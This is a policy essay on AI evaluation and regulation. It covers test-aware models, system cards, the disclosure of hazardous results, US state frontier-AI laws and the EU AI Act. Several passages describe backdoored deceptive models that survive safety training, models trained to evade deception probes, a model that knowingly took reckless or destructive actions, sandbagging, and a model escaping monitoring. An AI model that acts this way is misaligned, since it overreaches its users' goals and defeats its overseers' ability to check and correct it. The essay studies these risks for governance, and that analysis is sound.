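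Defeat devices were already illegal, so regulators mainly changed how they looked for them. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any vehicle under normal driving conditions as well as in the standard laboratory cycles. The European Union began requiring on-road tests for new car types in 2017, a change it had been preparing before the scandal. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

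AI regulators can copy part of this approach by keeping the standard test, adding unpredictable ones closer to real use, and investigating when the results differ. But the company finally gave an explanation because regulators threatened to refuse approval. US states have no such power over frontier models, although the federal bills would create one.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, so a ban made sense and prosecutors could look for the people responsible. A model may gain the ability to recognise tests through general improvements in reasoning, without its developer intending it, so a ban on building that ability would catch only the rare deliberate case. Cars also pollute on every trip, so a few hours of driving exposed the gap between test and road emissions, whereas a model might deceive someone once in many thousands of conversations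 and leave no obvious trace. Volkswagen's software checked a handful of signals, while a model can draw on everything in its instructions, files and tools.

Someone could still deliberately build a model with the equivalent of a defeat device. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively only when a particular trigger appeared. The deceptive behaviour persisted through three standard kinds of safety training, and adversarial training taught the models to hide it better. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would probably have seen a well-behaved model.

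### Realistic tests

The obvious way to keep a model from recognising a test is to make the test look like real use. AIAIAI.FYI advises software builders to use realistic data and tool responses in their tests, because inconsistencies can reveal the test to the model. Some inconsistencies are easy to fix, such as a customer database in which every account opened on the same day.

Better tests will help for a while, but evaluators have to keep improving them as models get better at spotting signs of a test. Some situations are also hard to stage convincingly. A model may reasonably doubt that a stranger has just given it control of a power station, yet evaluators most want to rule out deception in situations like that.

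Realism also conflicts with safety. AISI deliberately enabled internet access in the test that led to the nine harmful runs, as was then its standard practice for hacking tests, but it has since stopped doing so. Cutting the connection protects outsiders but gives the model another sign that its environment is artificial.

### Examining the model's internals

Evaluators can also examine a model's internals for signs that it recognises a test or knows that it is doing something wrong. A model can't withhold its code from them, as Volkswagen's engineers could. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, which its behaviour alone might not have revealed.

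But internal activity has to be interpreted. Anthropic's 43% figure depends on an investigator's tools and on a judge's view of what counts as connecting awareness to a choice. Detection probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, can also be evaded. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* cites Schoen and colleagues, who trained models to evade probes the models had not encountered before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Outside auditors are in a weaker position because they rarely get access to models' internal activity.

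### Monitoring in use

The closest equivalent of the on-road emissions test is to watch the model while it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes how developers now commonly use one AI model to review another's actions, written reasoning, or both, and to block an action before it does harm. Because the model is doing real work, developers don't have to make a test look real.

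AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, warned that auditing, monitoring and investigating AI systems might all become harder. AISI's later testing indicated that several of the properties that make monitoring work were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

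The monitors need testing too. Developers often build them from their own internal models, so a flaw in the model may recur in the monitor. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and check specific claims about its monitors, such as whether they cover every internal use of the model and whether they would detect a model that had started running without authorisation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The proposal would give auditors something more useful to check than whether the developer ran its tests, but it deliberately leaves out how to contain a model once a monitor has flagged a problem.

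A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would still have to rely heavily on tests. Developers use new models internally before selling them, and monitoring that use can provide some evidence, but a company's staff are a narrow sample of a model's eventual users. Monitoring can also reveal deception too late to correct it. Volkswagen could recall its cars after its emissions cheating was discovered, but overseers may be unable to withdraw a model that deceived them to escape their control.

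## Model cards, system cards and information that aids misuse

AI developers took their usual format for reporting test results from fairness research. The system cards that companies publish with frontier models descend from the model card, a short document meant to show which groups of people a system works poorly for. Developers applied this template to frontier risks largely by choice, before any law required it, and they inherited its assumption that results are safe to publish.

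### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They complained that people discovered a system's bias only after using it. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and her later work with others showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Electronics makers supply datasheets showing how a component performs under different conditions, but buyers of face recognition software got nothing similar.

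A model card has nine fields and runs to one or two pages. Its central idea is to break results down by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why combinations matter with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company had hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory jobs. The court reasoned that because the company hired women and Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women.

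The sample model card for a smile detector shows that when the software labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. A second card covers software that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth performed much more evenly, so a card needs updating whenever the model changes.

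Whether model cards worked in the field they came from is harder to establish. The proposal gave these two examples and left how readers would use the cards to future research. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card's accuracy depended on its writer's integrity, and they recommended third-party audits as well. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative AI, notes that model cards recommend reporting results by subgroup but don't require it, and that they rarely include how much results vary between runs. It proposes "Fairness Cards" that would require both.

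### From model cards to system cards

A smile detector performs one task, so its developer can list the intended uses and compare errors across groups, but a general-purpose model has no such list of uses. OpenAI called its document for GPT-4o a system card, although the file is named "modelcard". The document covers both the model and the safeguards around it, includes outside assessments of the model's ability to act autonomously, and refers readers to a full evaluation under the company's framework for dangerous capabilities.

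Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to about 210 pages. Each of the nine original fields has some counterpart in it:

| Model card field | Anthropic's September 2026 card |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date and two versions of one model |
| Intended use | A usage policy, and rules on who may use each version |
| Factors that change performance | Mainly whether safeguards are on, and in places language |
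| Metrics | Different ones for each of seven areas of testing |
| Evaluation data | Public benchmarks and in-house tests |
| Training data | A short, general description |
| Results by group | About seven pages on bias and integrity |
| Ethical considerations | Long sections on weapons, cyberattacks, alignment and the model's own welfare |
| Caveats | Discussions of blind spots and of how reliable the alignment tests are |

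Bias and integrity take up seven pages, about 3% of the card, compared with 49 pages on alignment and 27 on model welfare. Those seven pages also cover political even-handedness and elections. The part closest to the original idea is a benchmark that checks whether the model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people, which does not measure error rates for each group of users. An employer who wanted to know how the model ranks male and female applicants would have to test it.

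Still, seven pages is longer than an entire model card was supposed to be, and the added sections contain findings that a company might prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low", and reported that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, although the research group METR also tested the model's ability to speed up AI research.

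Publication can expose a company's decisions to criticism, too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the June predecessors, disclosed a safeguard aimed at people using the model to develop frontier AI. The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this the damaging part of the safety story. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it to describe a replacement that hands such requests to a weaker model, as its other safeguards do. The timing doesn't prove that criticism caused the change, but disclosing the safeguard made the criticism possible.

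Mitchell and colleagues wanted people affected by a model to be able to use its card to seek a remedy, but few of those people will read a 210-page card. In practice they rely on specialists such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that he now concentrates on what is new in each system card because he has covered so many.

### How much developers disclose

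Anthropic's cards are unusually detailed for the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their energy use or the risks they tested for. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40.7 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

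Part of the fall comes from a change in method. Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators, made several harder to satisfy, and scored some companies for the first time. But some companies did become more secretive. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

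Most companies publish some results from risk tests, but they seldom publish enough about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model may have memorised the answers.

The fairness template doesn't fit every risk. One indicator gives a company a point if it discloses the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce its risk evaluations. That is reasonable for a test of stereotypes, but a responsible developer might have to forgo the point for a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, because the disclosure could itself aid misuse.

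### Results that help an attacker

A general statement about a dangerous capability is usually safe to publish. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in well-defended software with little human direction. Attackers would have guessed most of this. The details are far more useful to them, particularly a working attack on an unfixed flaw. In biology, the hazardous details may be expert questions with model answers that solve a difficult step in making a pathogen.

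Results about safeguards raise the same problem. Anthropic's September card separates coverage (which harmful requests the filters are meant to catch) from robustness (how hard the filters are to get past). Publishing precise details of either would help an attacker choose what to ask for or how to ask. Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to leave out private or proprietary information, but did not provide for test results that are dangerous to disclose. They did not need to, because knowing that a smile detector misjudges older men does little to help anyone cause harm.

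Developers and governments have partly replaced full publication with four alternatives, the simplest of which is a redacted report. Anthropic's September card links to a redacted version of its August risk report, and California's SB 53 also lets developers redact what they must publish. Redaction protects the dangerous details, but readers can't tell what else was removed.

A second substitute is an outside reviewer with access to the full version, such as the auditors that Illinois will require. A third is government testing, which is similar except that officials can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons that a company could not lawfully hold. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested Anthropic's models before release. A fourth is restricted release, in which the developer limits access to the model as well as to information about it.

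### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, described a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic cited the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. A security flaw is useful to attackers only until someone fixes it, so defenders with a few months' head start could fix many flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

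Anthropic later turned this into a standing arrangement with two versions of each model. In June, according to the article *Behold Mythos!*, Mythos 5 went first to Glasswing partners, while anyone could pay to use Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. When someone asked Fable for help in a restricted area, a weaker model answered. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never involved this switch. By November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

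Other developers have similar schemes. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's Daybreak and a Google programme for vetted defenders, and points out that the models businesses can buy off the shelf are now deliberately less advanced than those the laboratories have.

Governments can restrict access as well. According to a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with US export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. The suspension included Fable even though Anthropic had built its safeguards to make it suitable for general use.

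Restricted release changes a model card's purpose. Mitchell and colleagues wrote mainly for people choosing a model, who could compare cards and then try the software. The public readers of the Mythos Preview card could only judge whether Anthropic was handling the model responsibly. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should first decide whom a disclosure is for and what decisions it should inform. A single document cannot easily serve both customers and regulators, and it should not help attackers.

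Restricting access to a model also removes the check that exposed faults in older systems. Buolamwini needed only her own face to find a fault in commercial software. With a restricted model, the people who can look for faults are mostly those the developer has approved, and they may be reluctant to report what they find for fear of losing access.

### Secrecy and weak evidence

A company that says its results are too dangerous to publish may be withholding information that would help someone build a weapon, or it may be hiding a badly designed test with too few participants. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot create trust by itself. The report tracks what 13 developers publish about the effects of their models. Its two researchers reviewed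 more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

The transparency index strengthens this objection. Wan and colleagues found that companies are most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Most of that information would do little to help someone build a weapon, so security can't explain the bulk of the secrecy. Commercial advantage and fear of lawsuits are likelier reasons.

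Claims about dangerous capabilities can also work as advertising. A company that calls a model too dangerous to sell is telling customers and investors how capable the model is, and the company has little reason to publish evidence that would make the danger look smaller.

The usual reply is that companies can withhold information from the public and still share it with some outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" policy, in which companies publish information and outsiders confirm their safety claims. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and giving independent evaluators a safe harbour, meaning protection from legal action for good-faith research. Whistleblowers are especially useful for exposing unjustified redactions, since an employee may know that a blacked-out paragraph contains only an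 embarrassing result.

This reply is convincing only if the verification happens, and Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let third parties test their models before release. But developers could also publish much more without helping attackers, because the method of a test is usually less dangerous than its content. A company that compares novices using its model with novices using only a search engine can safely reveal how many people took part, what training they had, how long they worked, and what result it decided in advance to treat as dangerous. Readers could then discount a trial with six participants without seeing the questions. An outside reviewer could confirm that the redactions cover only hazardous details.

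### Why an average is a poor measure of misuse

Better disclosure still wouldn't settle which number to report. A fairness report averages over people who mostly aren't trying to defeat the system, but someone who wants a model's help with an attack can try again with different wording. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, a person who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

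Real attempts are not independent, which makes the average less informative still. Suppose a developer tests a filter against 100 styles of attack, with ten prompts in each. The filter stops every prompt in 99 of the styles and none in the last. It has again blocked 99% of harmful requests, but anyone who knows the last style will succeed every time. If $w_i$ is the share of test prompts in style $i$ and $f_i$ is the filter's failure rate for that style, then

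$$\text{reported failure rate} = \sum_i w_i f_i \qquad\text{but}\qquad \text{a skilled attacker's success rate} = \max_i f_i$$

The first figure here is 1% and the second is 100%. Once somebody posts the method online, it is available to unskilled attackers too.

Mitchell and colleagues' main idea, breaking down results by group, helps here. A table of results for each style of attack would show where the model is weak, just as results by group revealed the errors on older men. Misuse needs this breakdown even more than fairness does, but it is harder to produce because attackers invent new styles after the developer has published the results, whereas a fairness auditor can list the relevant groups before testing begins.

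The value of a clean result therefore depends on how hard testers looked. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That finding would be more reassuring after a thousand hours of expert effort than after ten, so a useful card would give the hours, the testers' skill and their level of access. It would also show how often the filters block legitimate work, because a developer can make any filter look stronger by making it block more requests. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5.1's filters still stop some harmless requests.

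A single score can also hide differences in severity. Help with a phishing email and help with a pathogen might each count as one failure, although the second could be millions of times worse. Case reports avoid some of this problem. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe Anthropic's September *Threat Intelligence Report*, which covers misuse that the company disrupted, including work on a domestic surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments and other developers can use such cases, unlike a percentage, to recognise similar attempts, but the cases come only from users whom Anthropic caught.

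## Colorado's impact assessments and California's safety frameworks

A developer that publishes a worrying test result may have no duty to act on it. Colorado in 2024 and California in 2025 each passed a law requiring companies to write down their procedures for managing a risk and then follow them. Colorado's law covered discrimination, and the legislature repealed it before it took effect. California's law covers catastrophic risks from frontier models, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

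### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about Colorado residents in education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. It required developers of these systems, and the businesses that use them (deployers), to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law that means roughly what a careful business would do in the same position, so a company could do everything it had promised and still break the law.

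Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment for each system, repeating it every year and within 90 days of a substantial change. Some businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from these duties. The attorney general could demand an assessment, but it was otherwise confidential and not subject to the state's open-records law. In New York City, by contrast, the public can read audits of hiring software, but employers need not act on them.

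A company could earn credit by following the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides a company's work into govern, map, measure and manage. A bank using a lending tool might put someone in charge of it, list the people it affects, compare approval rates by group, and change the cut-off if the gap is too wide. In Colorado, a deployer's programme had to be reasonable in light of the NIST framework or an equivalent. A company that found and fixed its own violation also had a defence if it otherwise complied with a recognised framework.

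NIST's framework lists activities and sets no limit on harm, so a company can apply it to almost any risk. A supplement NIST published in 2024, for example, covers both harmful bias and information about biological weapons. But the framework leaves someone else to decide how much risk is acceptable. For discrimination, existing civil rights law partly determines this.

### Lawsuit and repeal

Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Businesses disliked it, and Governor Jared Polis had reservations. Legislators failed to rewrite it in a special session in August 2025 and instead postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

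On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reports xAI's argument that the act violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

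The Justice Department (2026) objected on constitutional equal protection grounds that companies would have to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while the act exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity. That exemption covered only systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants.

Accounts differ on what stopped enforcement of Colorado's old AI act, though they may both be true. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cites the attorney general's assurance that he would not enforce the act that summer.

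FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the replacement bill appeared on 1 May and that Polis signed it on 14 May.

### What the 2026 act dropped and kept

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the impact assessment and the credit for following NIST guidance. Companies no longer have to tell the attorney general when they discover that a system has discriminated.

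Developers must still tell deployers a tool's purpose, its known limits and the kinds of data used to train it. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. When a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first.

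The new act does add some exposure to lawsuits. In a case under the state's existing discrimination laws, a court must divide fault between developer and deployer. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the act also voids contract clauses that make one party pay for the other's discrimination, and many software contracts may contain such clauses. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

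PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as moving the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is true for individuals, who have a right to an explanation after a bad outcome, but much less true for groups. The revised law doesn't require anyone to check whether a tool rejects more women than men. One applicant's explanation cannot reveal that disparity, just as one defendant's COMPAS score could not reveal a difference between groups.

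The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its detailed rules were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final. The attorney general's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay the act. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was continuing. On 20 November, IAPP still gave 1 January as the starting date.

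No Colorado business ever had to complete the impact assessment in the 2024 act. The act therefore provides no evidence on whether such assessments reduce discrimination, and no compliance record to guide anyone who borrows its assessment for frontier AI.

### The same form for a biological weapon

Suppose a developer had to complete the impact assessment in Colorado's 2024 act for a general-purpose model that could help a novice past a difficult step in making a pathogen. The act required the assessment to include seven items.

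| Required content | Answer for this model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits | Help with writing, coding and research | Easy to answer, but the developer never intended the dangerous use |
| Foreseeable risks of discrimination, and steps taken against them | Help with a weapon; filters and account bans | Works as a question once "weapon" replaces "discrimination" |
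| Types of data going in and outputs coming out | Almost any text, image or file; almost any text or code | True of every general-purpose model, so it says little |
| Data used to customise the system | Perhaps a company's own documents | Matters mainly if customising weakens the safeguards |
| Metrics for performance and known limitations | How novices do with and without the model; how often filters fail | Carries over, though some details are dangerous to share |
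| Transparency measures, such as telling consumers that AI is in use | Nothing relevant | No useful answer, because the victims of an attack may never use the model |
| Monitoring after release, and safeguards for users | Watching for suspicious accounts and blocking them | Carries over, unless anyone can download the model and run it privately |

The impact assessment's fields on metrics and monitoring carry over best, and Colorado's confidentiality rule suits them. Only the attorney general can read an assessment, which does little to inform job applicants but is a fairly sensible way to handle details about a pathogen.

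Suppose 20% of novices complete the difficult step with a search engine and 35% complete it with the model. Neither the form nor any settled standard sets a threshold for deciding whether a rise of 15 points is too much. The developer could enter both figures in the risk field, describe its filters and release the model.

The form also assigns the work to the wrong company. Colorado's deployers wrote the assessments, and a school that uses a model to draft letters does not know what the model can do in virology. Developers had to give deployers documentation, but their duty of care covered only risks from "intended and contracted uses", and no developer sells a model for making weapons. The act also excluded chatbots whose usage policy prohibited harmful content, even if they could still produce it, unless they played a substantial part in a consequential decision.

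Colorado's assessment has no field for some of what matters most for this model. A thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, before the developer releases it, and employees could misuse it internally. The developer also needs to decide in advance which test result would stop a release, whereas Colorado's assessment started with a system that a business was already deploying.

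### What SB 53 requires instead

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, addresses several of these gaps (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its most demanding duties apply to large frontier developers, which it defines by revenue and the computing power used in training. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it at least once a year.

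The framework describes how the developer handles ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards when a model reaches them
4. reviewing the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using outside assessors
6. updating the framework
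7. protecting unreleased weights
8. responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out the framework
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

For the pathogen model, the developer would have to explain how it decides that a model gives too much help, what it does in that case, and how it protects the weights from theft. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results, and a system card can serve as that report. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from internal use. If it redacts a published document, it must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years.

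But the developer chooses its own thresholds. In the earlier example, one company could set its limit at a rise of 10 points and another at 30, and both could comply. Colorado's 2024 act would have let a court decide that a company's efforts were not good enough. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own framework, but can't object that the framework is weak. A developer gets no special credit for following NIST, since it only has to describe how it uses such standards.

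SB 53 gives companies an incentive to keep their safety promises vague. A company that promises to test every model for weapons knowledge before release can be caught breaking that promise, which is much harder if it only promises to test "as appropriate". Because a vague promise isn't false, it may not violate the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### How safety frameworks spread

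According to the California legislature's findings in SB 53, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frontier safety frameworks, though their reporting was inconsistent.

Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, adapted from the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models with more dangerous capabilities need stronger safeguards. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been promoting policies of this kind. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

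Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. METR counted 12 companies that had published a framework by spring 2025.

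SB 53 turned this practice into law. Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, according to California Legislature documents. The California Governor's Office called the law a model for the nation in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In his signing statement, Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

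New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to SB 53. The act also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

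Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law uses the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's, and the same casualty and damage figures to define a catastrophe. Its fines match New York's, and it adds a yearly audit. Dolowitz and Marsh would call this a combination. The identical figures are much better evidence of borrowing than a shared title would be.

### What the frameworks have in common

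METR has compared the published frameworks and listed their common elements. Most set capability thresholds and describe safeguards for release, security for model weights, internal accountability and a process for updates. SB 53 has a counterpart to each of these. METR's list also includes full elicitation, which means testing a model hard enough to reveal its full capabilities, and conditions for stopping a release or halting development.

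California's ten topics neither mention elicitation nor include a duty to stop. A developer has to review its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", but it may still decide to go ahead. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, the transfer was incomplete. Without a stopping rule, a company can record that its model has crossed a threshold and carry on. The omission of elicitation also matters, because a model that underperforms on a dangerous-capability test may never appear to cross the threshold.

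If a developer writes a stopping rule into its framework, SB 53 makes the rule enforceable. But the developer can later remove the rule, as long as it publishes the new version of the framework and a justification within 30 days.

### Legal, imitative and professional pressure

All three of DiMaggio and Powell's causes of isomorphism seem to have played a part here, though at different times. Legal pressure can't explain the first frameworks, because no law required them, but since 2025 it has probably kept large developers from abandoning theirs. The Seoul commitments fall in between, since governments publicly asked for them but could not enforce them.

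Imitation is a more likely explanation for the companies that signed in Seoul. They had nine months to produce a document about risks that nobody knew how to measure well, and three prominent rivals had already published examples. DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to copy each other under that kind of uncertainty.

Professional ties were probably strongest at the start. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, safety researchers still move between the laboratories, and groups such as METR have worked with more than one of them. People who share training and test methods would probably write similar documents even without copying each other, so Das and Guha's warning about government AI registers applies here.

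The best evidence that the frameworks reflect learning is that some have changed what companies do. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 after tests of whether the model could help people make weapons were inconclusive. The safeguards included filters, which cost money and block some legitimate work, so a company interested only in appearances would have had reason to interpret its tests more generously. Companies have also revised their frameworks after using them, which suggests that staff read them.

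Other revisions suggest that safety frameworks can keep their form while losing their function. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training when its safeguards fell behind, arguing that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. Anthropic may be right, but a promise that holds only while competitors behave well protects the public least when competition is fiercest and protection is most needed.

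Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock's idea of isomorphic mimicry probably describes the late adopters better than the pioneers. A company that copied the headings to meet a summit deadline had less reason to build a testing team than one that wrote the headings around a team it already had. We can't tell from the published text alone which companies did which. It would help to know whether a framework ever led a company to take a burdensome step it would otherwise have avoided. SB 53's reports may eventually provide some of that evidence, though only in summary form.

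### Why Colorado's law fell while California's spread

It is tempting to conclude that legislators care more about catastrophes than about discrimination. But California had already tried a stricter frontier law, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53. He objected that it singled out the largest models without considering whether companies were using them in risky settings. Setting SB 1047 beside the other laws changes the picture:

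| | The law sets a standard of acceptable risk | Companies mainly document and disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Colorado 2024: repealed before it started | Colorado 2026: starts in January 2027; New York City's hiring law: in force |
| Frontier risks | SB 1047: vetoed; New York's first RAISE bill: weakened | SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the Illinois law: all enacted |

The outcome follows the type of duty more closely than the type of risk. There are too few laws to prove this, and Illinois complicates the pattern by adding a compulsory audit. Still, laws that require companies to write and follow their own rules have been much easier to pass than laws that set a standard those rules must meet. The spread of SB 53 is therefore evidence that companies and governors can accept the template, but only weak evidence that it reduces risk.

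The subject still made some difference, because a law that covers fewer organisations draws less opposition. Colorado's act covered many ordinary employers, landlords and lenders, most of whom would have had to build a risk programme from scratch. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on a few very rich companies, most of which already had a framework, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller firms. Latham & Watkins similarly contrasts Colorado's attention to downstream uses with California's focus on developers.

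Colorado's discrimination rules were also easier to attack in court and in politics. Measuring outcomes by race and sex invites an equal protection claim, and in a press release the Justice Department accused Colorado of making companies adopt "woke DEI ideology". No comparable argument applies to testing whether a model helps with pathogens. The free-speech argument could still apply to SB 53, which requires developers to publish statements about their own risks. President Trump has also signed an executive order challenging state AI laws, and not only those about fairness.

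## The EU AI Act's rules by use and rules by model

Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated large AI models without considering how companies used them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, by contrast, regulated AI almost entirely by use. Lawmakers then realised that a general-purpose model has no particular use for such rules to cover, so before passing the Act in 2024 they added separate duties for the most capable models. The Act now combines rules by use, designed largely with discrimination in mind, and rules by model, designed for frontier risks.

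### The 2021 proposal

The Commission sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to put heavy duties on a longer list of uses it called high-risk. That list, in Annex III of the Act, includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing, migration and the courts. AI that controls the safety of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk.

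Regulating AI by use suits the risk of discrimination. Software that ranks songs and software that ranks job applicants may use the same mathematics, but only bias in the second can deny someone a job. The provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that develops it) must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The format came from EU product law, under which a manufacturer checks a toy or a machine against the rules and attaches a CE mark. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) estimated that high-risk products made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market, so most AI products would have avoided the heaviest duties.

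### Why a general-purpose model did not fit

The proposal classified a system's risk by its "intended purpose", which the provider chose. In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the proposal did not class foundation models (general-purpose models from which companies build other products) as high-risk, although they thought lawmakers might add rules for these models. ChatGPT's release three months later made the gap hard to ignore.

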